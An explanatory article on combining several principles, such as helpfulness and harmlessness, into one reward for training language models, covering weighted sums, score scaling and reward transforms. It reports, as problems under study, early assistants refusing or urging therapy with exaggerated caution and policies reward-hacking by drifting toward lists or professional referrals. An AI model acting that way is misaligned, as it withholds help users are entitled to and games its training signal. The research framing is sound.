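# Weighing several principles in one reward when training language models

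## What it means to weigh several principles in one reward

Developers of chat assistants usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers tend to want responses that are helpful, harmless, honest and concise. Each of these is a principle, a stated standard for responses, and a developer can score each one separately. Training needs one number per response, so developers usually multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. On many requests the weights hardly matter, because the same response does well on every score. When the principles favor different responses, the weights determine which one training reinforces.

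### How the training works

The basic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on example conversations until it answers questions. Next, they show people prompts with two responses each, ask them to pick the better response, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they have the first model answer many prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the first model to earn higher scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this recipe in 2022, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

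In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. For a language model, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*).

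The reward model's scores have no natural unit, and only the differences between them matter. If response A scores $r_A$ and response B scores $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{r_B-r_A})$. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the choices people made. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) use this score directly as the reward for training the language model, and admit that they have "no good reason" for doing so beyond precedent. They suspect that a reward that punished bad behaviour more heavily might work better.

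To update the policy, the training algorithm samples responses from it and subtracts a baseline from each response's score. The result is the response's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, calculates the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt.

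A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the model it started from. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

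where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its start. How much of this penalty a project needs is a practical matter: Bai and colleagues set theirs at 0.001 and thought it might be doing nothing at all.

This loop works the same way wherever $R$ comes from. $R$ can be one reward model, a program that checks an answer, or a sum of many scores.

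### A weight as an exchange rate

A single request often falls under more than one principle. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an email address. A reward model trained only on harmlessness scored a refusal higher than an informative reply, apparently on privacy grounds, and one trained only on helpfulness did the opposite. A model trained on both also scored the informative reply higher than the refusal, but gave it a lower score than the helpfulness-only model did.

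With separate scores $r_1$ to $r_n$, one for each principle, the weighted sum is

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

Researchers also call this linear scalarization. The weights set an exchange rate between scores. If $w_1$ is twice $w_2$, a response that gains one point on the first score can lose two points on the second and keep the same total. Only the ratios between weights affect which response has the highest total, so developers often make the weights add up to 1. (Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving $\beta$.) The exchange rate is meaningful only if the units of the scores are known, so how developers produce the scores and bring them to a common scale matters as much as the weights.

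Suppose a user is locked out of a flat and asks how to pick the lock. Response A gives full instructions, response B suggests a locksmith, explains the legal options and gives partial help, and response C refuses. The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 1. Harm avoidance has weight $w$ and helpfulness has weight $1-w$.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance | Sum at w = 0.25 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.8 |
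|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full instructions | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.75** | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B, locksmith, legal routes, partial help | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | **0.70** | 0.76 |
| C, refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.55 | **0.82** |

The three sums are $0.9-0.6w$ for A, $0.6+0.2w$ for B and $0.1+0.9w$ for C. A and B tie at $w = 0.375$, and B and C tie at about $w = 0.714$. The full instructions (A) have the highest sum when $w$ is below 0.375, the locksmith reply (B) when it is between 0.375 and 0.714, and the refusal (C) when it is above 0.714.

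The exchange rate, $w/(1-w)$, determines the switching points. Going from A to B loses 0.3 of helpfulness and gains 0.5 of harm avoidance, so B scores higher once a point of harm avoidance is worth more than 0.6 points of helpfulness, which happens when $w$ passes 0.375. Going from B to C loses 0.5 of helpfulness and gains only 0.2 of harm avoidance, so the refusal wins only once the rate passes 2.5, which requires a much heavier weight. The switches are abrupt. Raising $w$ from 0.37 to 0.38 changes the winner from lock-picking instructions to a locksmith's number, which remains the winner as $w$ goes from 0.40 to 0.70.

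Training makes this jump more gradual. If the policy produces all three responses at $w = 0.5$, their average reward is about 0.617, so B has an advantage of +0.083, A of −0.017 and C of −0.067. One update makes B somewhat more likely and the others somewhat less likely. The KL penalty also keeps the policy from always choosing B. The best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. With three equally likely responses at the start and $\beta = 0.1$, that policy gives B 63% of the time, A 23% and C 14%. With $\beta = 0.02$, it gives B more than 99% of the time. The highest-scoring response changes at the switching points, but close to them a policy can still give both answers.

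One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates, so improving one score always means losing on another. A, B and C are all on the front. Suppose a fourth reply, D, lists some lock-picking tools and then lectures the user about burglary, scoring 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harm avoidance. B scores higher than D on both, so D is not on the front, and no choice of weights between 0 and 1 makes D the winner.

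The points on a Pareto front are not ranked against each other, so researchers use weights to choose among them. A front can include points that no weights select, and this limit of weighted sums has led researchers to constraints and thresholds. Researchers usually apply the definition of Pareto optimality to whole policies; *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) defines a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a policy's expected reward is the same weighted sum of its average scores.

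### From one mixed score to rubrics

Lambert traces the modern form of learning from human comparisons to 2017 work on agents that played Atari games, and its use on language models to 2019. The conflict between principles became prominent in 2022, when Bai and colleagues were training an assistant at Anthropic. Their crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both sets of comparisons, so the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depended largely on how much of each kind of data they used.

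To measure the conflict, the team trained reward models on mixtures from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, in steps of 10%, with the total fixed at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other, which means they systematically preferred the wrong response. The conflict also appeared in early versions of the assistants, which met any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising therapy to users who voiced any displeasure. The researchers attribute this to flat refusals, which score very well on hostile prompts and are easy to learn, whereas being helpful takes skill. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which in effect gave helpfulness more weight.

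Two of their findings are reasons not to overstate the conflict. Adding good summaries as a third goal did not make the large reward models worse at the other two. Larger models also coped better with the conflict. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness in the reward model's training loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

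The next step was to separate the principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with an assistant trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, and took the harmlessness feedback from an AI system working from written principles. *Safe RLHF* (2023) went further by having people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and keeping the two as separate objectives, with a trade-off that changed during training. Its stated reason was that mixing the two into one objective is "unreliable". This was an established line of research by 2026, and according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies in it still reduce the separate rewards to a single number, using a fixed weighted sum or a more elaborate method. It is hard to know how far that holds for the leading commercial assistants, because their makers do not publish full details of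 their training.

Tanwar and Atanasova have since re-examined the single mixed reward model. They trained 54 reward models on the data of Bai and colleagues, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. The mixed model got right only 57% of the helpfulness test items, and 62% of the harmlessness test items, that at least one of the specialised models got right. They trace the interference between the two goals to neurons that serve both. Copying those neurons' activity into the mixed model from the helpful model or from the harmless model pushed it in opposite directions.

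The 57% reflects a strict standard, since one of the two specialised models must be right whenever they disagree about a pair of responses. On plain accuracy, the mixed model stayed within eight points of the helpfulness model on all seventeen helpfulness tests. It fell far behind the harmlessness model mainly on trick questions, where the wrong answer looks more helpful. All 54 were also built on small models (the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families), and Bai and colleagues had found that the tension between the two goals eases as models get larger. On this evidence, mixed training does blur the two goals, but how badly it does so in a large model remains unknown.

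From 2025, rubrics made the scores much finer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, checks each criterion separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model write the list from a reference answer and sort the criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, each with a weight. Missing an Essential criterion invalidates the response, while an Optional criterion might concern brevity. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form of the reward, in which desirable features have positive weights and undesirable features have negative ones. A response earns the size of the weight for each desirable feature it has and each undesirable feature it avoids, and the reward is this total divided by the maximum possible.

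For the locked-out user, a rubric might give +5 for naming a lawful way back in, +3 for explaining what proof of residence a locksmith will want, and −4 for step-by-step picking instructions. A version of B that does the first two and leaves out the instructions earns 12 out of 12. The refusal earns 4 out of 12, or 0.33, just for leaving out the instructions.

A reward can also apply weights at more than one level. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, makes the positive criteria's weights add up to 1, then uses a second weight, $\alpha$, to blend the rubric score with a score for the correct final answer. A criterion with weight $\rho$ in the rubric therefore counts for $(1-\alpha)\rho$ in the blend. A confirmed Pitfall violation cancels the credit altogether, so the reward is no longer just a weighted sum.

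### Why developers split the reward, and what it costs them

The main advantage of separate scores is that a developer can shift the trade-off between help and harm by changing $w$ and training again. In a reward model trained on overall preferences, that trade-off is implicit in thousands of individual choices, so shifting it requires new labels or a new data mixture. With separate scores, the developer can also see when the total rises while harm avoidance falls. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists this kind of debugging among the chief benefits. Updates are easier too, since a new rule about medical advice, for example, may require changes to only one score.

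Paunova estimates that labelling separate qualities costs two to three times as much as labelling overall preferences, though without citing a measurement. Scoring qualities separately also assumes that they don't overlap, but they often do. Recommending a locksmith is helpful and avoids harm, so B gets credit for the same sentence twice. A developer who added a third score for "responsible advice" would count that sentence a third time, which would raise the effective weight on caution without changing $w$.

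Intuitions about importance are a poor guide to choosing the weights. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. Setting the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 may not produce the behavior that user intended. In the lock example, $w = 0.25$ selects A, the full instructions, but many people who would sincerely say "three times as important" would still have wanted B. They meant a general ranking of values, whereas the weights set how much a point on one particular scale counts against a point on another. Kim and colleagues note that developers may be unable to name suitable weights before seeing the policies those weights produce, which can mean training and testing several models to find one setting.

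## Scoring each principle and making the scores comparable

Developers have four main ways to score responses on a principle. They can have people rate responses on a scale, which gives a rating from 0 to 4, for example, or compare responses on that principle alone, which gives a score with no fixed zero. They can also train a model to spot breaches of a written rule, which gives a probability, or have a judge check a list of criteria, which gives a yes or no. Because the weight multiplies these different kinds of number, a weight of 0.5 can have a large effect on the reward with one scorer and a negligible effect with another.

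### Rating each attribute

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is the first of NVIDIA's public HelpSteer datasets of ratings. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: overall helpfulness, correctness (all the relevant facts and no errors), coherence (clarity and consistency), complexity (the expertise needed to write the response) and verbosity (the amount of detail). Annotators rated each response on its own, so their work grew in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible comparisons between responses grows much faster.

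A developer then fits a reward model to the ratings by regression. The usual design adds a layer with one output per attribute to a pretrained language model, then trains the model to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the human ratings. One pass over a response gives all five scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the follow-up dataset, points out that under this method a response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. Scores from models trained on comparisons do not support that conclusion.

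Ratings are noisy. A single annotator rated each response in the first dataset, while *HelpSteer2* used at least three. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence in the first round. It rose to 0.79 and 0.43 after the team clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators and disputed samples. The team discarded about half of all annotations in the process, so part of the improvement comes from keeping the cases on which people agree.

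A five-point scale is also coarse. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses and say which one they preferred. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A regression model trained on the ratings cannot learn those preferences.

The attributes overlap, some of them heavily:

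| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Final agreement (kappa), HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

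A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness and helpfulness share about 89% of their variance. *HelpSteer2* attributes this to nearly all the responses being coherent (the average was 3.64 out of 4), so that factual accuracy determined how helpful a response was. Another possibility is that the same annotator gave all five ratings, and a good general impression raised several of them at once. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who weights helpfulness and correctness separately is mostly weighting the same thing twice. A later section covers the effects on training.

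A correlation also depends on which responses people rated. The correlation for coherence fell from 0.63 to 0.50 as stronger models made incoherent responses rare, and an attribute that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in other ratings.

Rating more attributes doesn't necessarily produce a better reward model overall. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested its reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0, and one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The extra attributes do provide separate scores that can be weighted. ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights change with the request, builds on ratings of this kind.

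### Comparing responses on one principle

In the second method, annotators compare two responses on a single principle instead of overall quality, for example by choosing the less harmful one. The developer then trains a separate reward model on the comparisons for each principle.

There is little evidence that comparing responses is easier than rating them. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose from six grades of preference, from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", and their raw agreement was only 0.49. They also preferred the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%), perhaps because they had read it last or because stronger models had written more of the second responses. Neither kind of data clearly produced the better reward model. The best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7 on RewardBench,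 and the one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7.

A model trained on one principle can be badly wrong about everything else. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their models on innocent requests that sound dangerous, which should be answered. The harmlessness models chose the answer 6% of the time and the helpfulness models 91%. On dangerous requests that should be refused, the harmlessness models were right 96% of the time and the helpfulness models 0.2%. If a developer adds two such scores, their errors must cancel in the right proportion on every prompt, and whether they do depends heavily on how the scores are scaled. Training one model on both kinds of comparison doesn't easily solve this, since their mixed models were right 64% of the time on the innocent requests and 42% on the dangerous ones.

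The first of two awkward properties of comparison models' scores is that each prompt has an arbitrary offset. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. A response that scores 4 on a question about cooking may therefore be worse than one that scores 2 on a question about tax. The offset cancels when a developer compares responses to one prompt, but it causes problems when anyone averages or rescales scores across prompts.

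A comparison model's score differences are log-odds, so their size reflects how reliably people agree, not how much they care. Suppose 95% of annotators find one response better formatted, and 75% find the other less harmful. Well-fitted models would put the first response about 2.9 points ahead on formatting and the second about 1.1 points ahead on harmlessness. If the two scores are weighted equally, the combined reward clearly favors the better-formatted response.

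### When several scores come from one network

Running a separate model for each principle takes a lot of compute, so developers often have one network produce several scores. Whether those scores interfere with each other depends partly on how the network computes them internally.

Tanwar and Atanasova measured how strongly each neuron in a helpfulness model responded to helpfulness data and labelled the top 10% as helpfulness neurons. They did the same for harmlessness, then switched off the labelled neurons by setting their activations to zero. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness model lost 12 percentage points on harmlessness tests and gained slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpfulness model without its helpfulness neurons lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support one objective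 and suppress the other.

The loss is good evidence that the neurons matter for their own objective. The gain is harder to interpret because the helpfulness model started far below chance on many harmlessness tests. Its score on dangerous requests, for example, rose from 0.2% to 14%, but any damage that makes a model's choices more random will raise a score that low. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that switching the neurons off pulled the reward scores toward zero, which a general loss of the ability to tell responses apart would also do.

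Their experiments on shared neurons partly avoid this problem. About half of the labelled neurons were common to both objectives, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2. They also copied the shared neurons' activity from the two specialised models into the mixed model. They scored the outcome +1 if the two models' activity moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if it moved accuracy in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, where random neurons gave +0.38, and −0.04 on helpfulness tests, which is hardly distinguishable from no pattern. So the evidence that the two objectives conflict over the same neurons comes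 mostly from eight harmlessness tests.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found that sharing a network can help. Their model, SMORM, uses one network to produce both a single overall score, trained on comparisons, and a set of attribute scores, trained on ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two errors. They combine the two kinds of data because comparisons are plentiful and good ratings are scarce.

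Zhang and colleagues built SMORM on a two-billion-parameter model and used it to train a policy on prompts unlike those in SMORM's own training data. A larger reward model judged the results in place of humans. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, worked well under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When the policy instead generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score, averaging did worse than the comparison model alone because the attribute model was weak. SMORM beat both methods in each setting. Zhang and colleagues also report that a jointly trained model with 7 billion parameters outscored one with 70 billion that used the same attribute ratings.

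Their theoretical result is only a lower bound on a response's average attribute score. Under certain assumptions, that average is at least $c\,r - \varepsilon$, where $r$ is the response's comparison score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. A higher comparison score therefore gives a higher lower bound, but the response with the higher bound can still have the lower average. Because the bound applies only to the average, a response could satisfy it by being correct and coherent while doing terribly on a third attribute, which is the case that matters when the attributes stand for different principles.

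The theorem assumes the attribute ratings and the comparisons are positively correlated overall, which is reasonable for HelpSteer2 but not for helpfulness and harmlessness on a dangerous request. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A shared network helps when the scores mostly agree, and the neuron evidence suggests it can hurt when they conflict.

### Written rules and checklists

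A third approach includes the principle in the scoring model's input. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent with 23 written rules, including rules against pretending to have a human identity and giving medical advice. Annotators took one rule at a time, tried to talk the agent into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. DeepMind then trained a single model that takes a rule and a conversation as input and estimates the probability that the agent broke the rule. A separate model, trained on ordinary comparisons, scored overall quality.

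With this method, annotators answer a much more definite question than "which response is less harmful?", and one model covers all the rules. However, when people rarely manage to break a rule, the model has few examples of a breach to learn from. Its output also measures how certain a breach is rather than how severe, so a response that certainly breaks a minor rule gets a worse score than one with a 30% chance of breaking a grave one. The weights have to make up for this. A later variant splits rules into smaller graded propositions, to which developers can fit weights.

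In the fourth method, the rubric, people write criteria instead of judging responses. The judge usually answers yes or no on each criterion, so the rubric for the locked-out user gives the same credit for a vague mention of a locksmith as for a full explanation of whom to call and what it costs. Anything the writer forgot to list doesn't affect the score.

The judge can also be wrong. The first HelpSteer team declined to use GPT-4 as an annotator because nobody had checked its ratings against people's. On RewardBench in 2024, GPT-4o picked the better response 86.7% of the time, several points below the best dedicated reward models. Judges have improved since, but a model in training can learn to exploit whatever errors remain, as a later section describes.

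Weights are easier to interpret when the criterion is yes-or-no. The score is either 0 or 1, so a weight of 5 means that meeting the criterion adds 5 points to the reward. With the other methods, a developer has to find out how much the score varies to know what a weight means.

### Why a weight means nothing without a range

In the example of the locked-out user, the locksmith reply (B) scored highest overall at equal weights. Suppose the developer replaces the harm scorer with one that turns each old score $s$ into $s' = 0.8 + 0.2s$. The new scorer ranks the three responses in the same order but never gives less than 0.8.

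| Response | Helpfulness | Old harm avoidance | New harm avoidance | Old sum at equal weights | New sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full instructions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | **0.88** |
| B, locksmith, legal routes, partial help | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | **0.70** | 0.78 |
| C, refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The lock-picking instructions now get the higher reward, even though nobody has changed the weights or their view of how serious burglary is. Moving from A to B used to gain 0.5 points of harm avoidance. It now gains only 0.1, which no longer makes up for the 0.3 points of helpfulness lost. To restore the old trade-off, the developer has to weight harm avoidance five times as heavily as helpfulness, which means raising its weight from 0.5 to about 0.83.

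Real scorers differ in range just as arbitrarily. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models but did not compare the size of their score gaps, because each model defines its own scale. They used only measures that stay the same when the scores are rescaled. Even models with the same architecture can differ. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed models gave scores closer to zero than their specialised ones, including on pairs that the mixed models got right. A developer who swaps one reward model for a newer version may therefore change the principles' effective weights while leaving the assigned weights the same.

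A shared scale doesn't make scores comparable either, because some scores vary more than others. All five HelpSteer2 attributes run from 0 to 4, but the standard deviation is 1.27 for correctness and 0.65 for coherence. At equal weights, a typical difference in correctness changes the total about twice as much as a typical difference in coherence.

Decision analysts face the same problem when they combine several objectives into a weighted sum, which they call an additive value function. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, explains how to build one. Each weight makes sense only relative to a stated range of the attribute, so in swing weighting, the practical procedure for choosing weights, people judge changes across that range rather than the attribute's general importance. They imagine an option that is at its worst on every attribute and pick the attribute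 they would most like to raise to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it. Dividing each rating by the range of the corresponding score gives the weight per point of that score.

In the lock example, helpfulness ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and the old harm score from 0.3 to 1.0. A developer who values going from the lowest to the highest score equally on both principles should set the weights in proportion to $1/0.8$ and $1/0.7$, so harm avoidance gets about 0.53. The new harm score ranges only from 0.86 to 1.0, so the same developer should give it a weight of about 0.85. B wins with both harm scores, as it should, because the developer's opinion hasn't changed.

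Swing weighting also makes the vague claim that helpfulness is "three times as important" precise. The claim now means that the gain in helpfulness from replacing a refusal with full instructions is worth three times the gain in safety from replacing full instructions with a refusal. If someone still agrees with it, the reward should favor response A.

However, the procedure works less well for language models. An analyst choosing an airport site can list the options and find the worst and best on each attribute, but a policy answers millions of different prompts. Possible responses to a request for a soup recipe hardly differ in harm, while those to a request about locks differ a lot. A single weight for harm can match only one of these ranges. The ranges also change during training, as the policy stops producing its worst responses.

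### Putting scores on a common scale

The simplest remedy is to standardize each score by subtracting its average over some set of responses and dividing by its standard deviation. The old and new harm scores for A, B and C have the same standardized values, so B wins at equal weights with either scorer.

Standardizing changes the trade-off between attributes only if the developer standardizes each score before adding them up. For PPO, *HelpSteer2* added up its weighted attribute scores first and then standardized the total. This sets the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another.

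Dividing a score by its standard deviation makes the result depend on the spread of the sample instead of the scorer's range, and that spread is also arbitrary. If almost every response in the sample is harmless, the standard deviation of the harm score is tiny, and dividing by it exaggerates trivial differences. In HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, perfect coherence is only about 0.6 standard deviations above the average, while complete incoherence is 5.6 below it, so a difference of one standard deviation is routine in one direction and severe in the other. With comparison models, each prompt also adds an arbitrary offset to the scores that is unrelated to quality, and a standard deviation taken across many prompts includes the variation in those offsets. Some algorithms avoid this by normalizing within each group of responses during training, but that causes other problems.

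Centring removes the offset. The developer picks a reference response for each prompt, scores it with the same reward model, and subtracts that score from the score of every other response to the prompt. A centred score of 0 means "as good as the reference", and a positive score means better. Centring alone does not change what the policy should learn, because subtracting the same amount from every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged. It becomes useful when the next step transforms the scores nonlinearly.

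### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), a separate group from the HelpSteer teams, proposed such a step in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They replace each score $r_i$ with

$$u_i = \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and add up the results. The formula follows from what they want the policy to do. Call a response good on a principle if people would prefer it to the reference response on that principle. For a comparison model, the chance of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$. Under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights the starting probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$, and if $R$ is the logarithm of the chance that a response is good and $\beta$ is 1, this factor is simply that chance. The trained policy then behaves as if someone had sampled from the starting model and thrown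 away every response that wasn't good.

With several principles, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the probabilities that the response is good on each principle. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the transformed scores gives the log probability that the response is good on every principle. A sum of raw scores has no such definite meaning.

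Two responses with centred scores of (4, −2) and (1, 1) on two principles both have a raw sum of 2, so weighting the principles equally gives them the same reward.

| Centred scores | Raw sum | Transformed scores | Transformed sum | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 2 | −0.018, −2.127 | −2.145 | 12% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.313, −0.313 | −0.627 | 53% |

The first response has a 98% chance of beating the reference on the first principle and a 12% chance on the second. After the transformation, the second response scores much higher than the first. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy produces the second response about 4.6 times as often as the first.

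A weighted sum of raw scores trades one principle against another at a constant rate. With $\log\sigma(z)$, the rate depends on the scores, because the slope is close to 1 when $z$ is very negative, one half at the reference, and close to 0 when $z$ is large. At scores of (4, −2), a small gain on the second principle is worth about 49 times as much as an equal gain on the first, while at (1, 1) the two gains are worth the same. The flattening at high scores helps even with a single score. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Raw scores raise the second response's probability relative to the first by a factor of about ten, though the reward model probably can't detect the difference reliably. Transformed scores raise it by a factor of only 1.01.

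The derivation assumes that the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses, and usually are, but whether someone finds a particular response helpful must not predict whether they find it harmless. This assumption could easily fail in the lock example, because annotators who assume the user lives in the flat will find the instructions both useful and safe, while those who suspect a burglar will find them neither. Multiplying the two probabilities then underestimates how often people judge the response both helpful and harmless.

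The transformation also relies on the size of each score meaning what the comparison model implies. If a badly fitted harm model shrinks all its gaps by half, the −2 above becomes −1, and a 12% chance of being good turns into 27%. The log-sigmoid corrects the offset, then, but not a wrong scale. (A model that estimates the probability of a broken rule needs no reference at all. The developer can take the logarithm of the probability that the response keeps the rule, though this too requires that the probabilities be accurate.)

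Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights because they see no clear interpretation for weighting them, but they say that the choice of reference plays a similar role. A low reference is easy to beat, so the score for that principle flattens early and training shifts toward the other principles. For a model trained on harmlessness alone, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of responses from the starting model. When they combined the two in reinforcement learning, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They kept it that high because the best plain weighted sum had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6. Someone still has to decide how the principles trade off, but they do so by deciding how good a response needs to be on each principle, which may be easier than choosing weights.

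Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on the data of Bai and colleagues, then trained a small PaLM 2 model on the transformed sum of their scores. For comparison, they ran ordinary weighted sums with nine different weights and reported the best. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both principles, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. It also did better when they skipped reinforcement learning and just picked the best of up to 191 responses, so easier training can't be the only reason for the improvement. Its responses had more balanced scores, while the weighted sum often produced responses that did very well on one principle and poorly on the other.

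In training on a single principle at a time, the transformation also reduced two forms of reward hacking. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores drifted toward answering in lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores drifted toward telling users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both were much less common with transformed scores. On the helpfulness task, the transformation helped only when its two steps were combined. Centring alone changed nothing, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid alone made results worse, because without centring the point where the curve flattens depends on each prompt's arbitrary offset.

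The comparison somewhat favours the transformation, because the test rewards doing well on both principles, which is what the transformed sum is designed to encourage. A developer willing to give up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness would want a different test, on which a weighted sum might do better. The larger reward model used to judge the results was also trained on the same human comparisons as the two small ones, so it could make the same mistakes.

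## Choosing fixed weights by hand, by search or by fitting to rankings

Putting scores on a common scale makes the meaning of a weight clear, but developers still need a way to choose good weights. Some set them by hand. Others try many values and keep the set that does best on a benchmark. Developers can also decide which responses should rank above others and use an optimizer to find weights that produce that order. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) developed this last method at OpenAI for handling unsafe requests and describe it in detail in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*.

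### Turning guidelines into scores

Mu and colleagues started with a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and written guidelines on unsafe requests. Usually, annotators would then rank responses according to the guidelines, but annotators fill gaps in any instructions with their own assumptions. In one OpenAI experiment, annotators ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Rankings also go out of date whenever the guidelines change.

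The guidelines cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assign each request a response type. A hard refusal contains only a short apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for people who may hurt themselves, acknowledges how the user feels and encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods of self-harm. The third type, "comply", is an ordinary helpful answer to a request that only sounds dangerous, such as asking the assistant to label a text as hateful or not.

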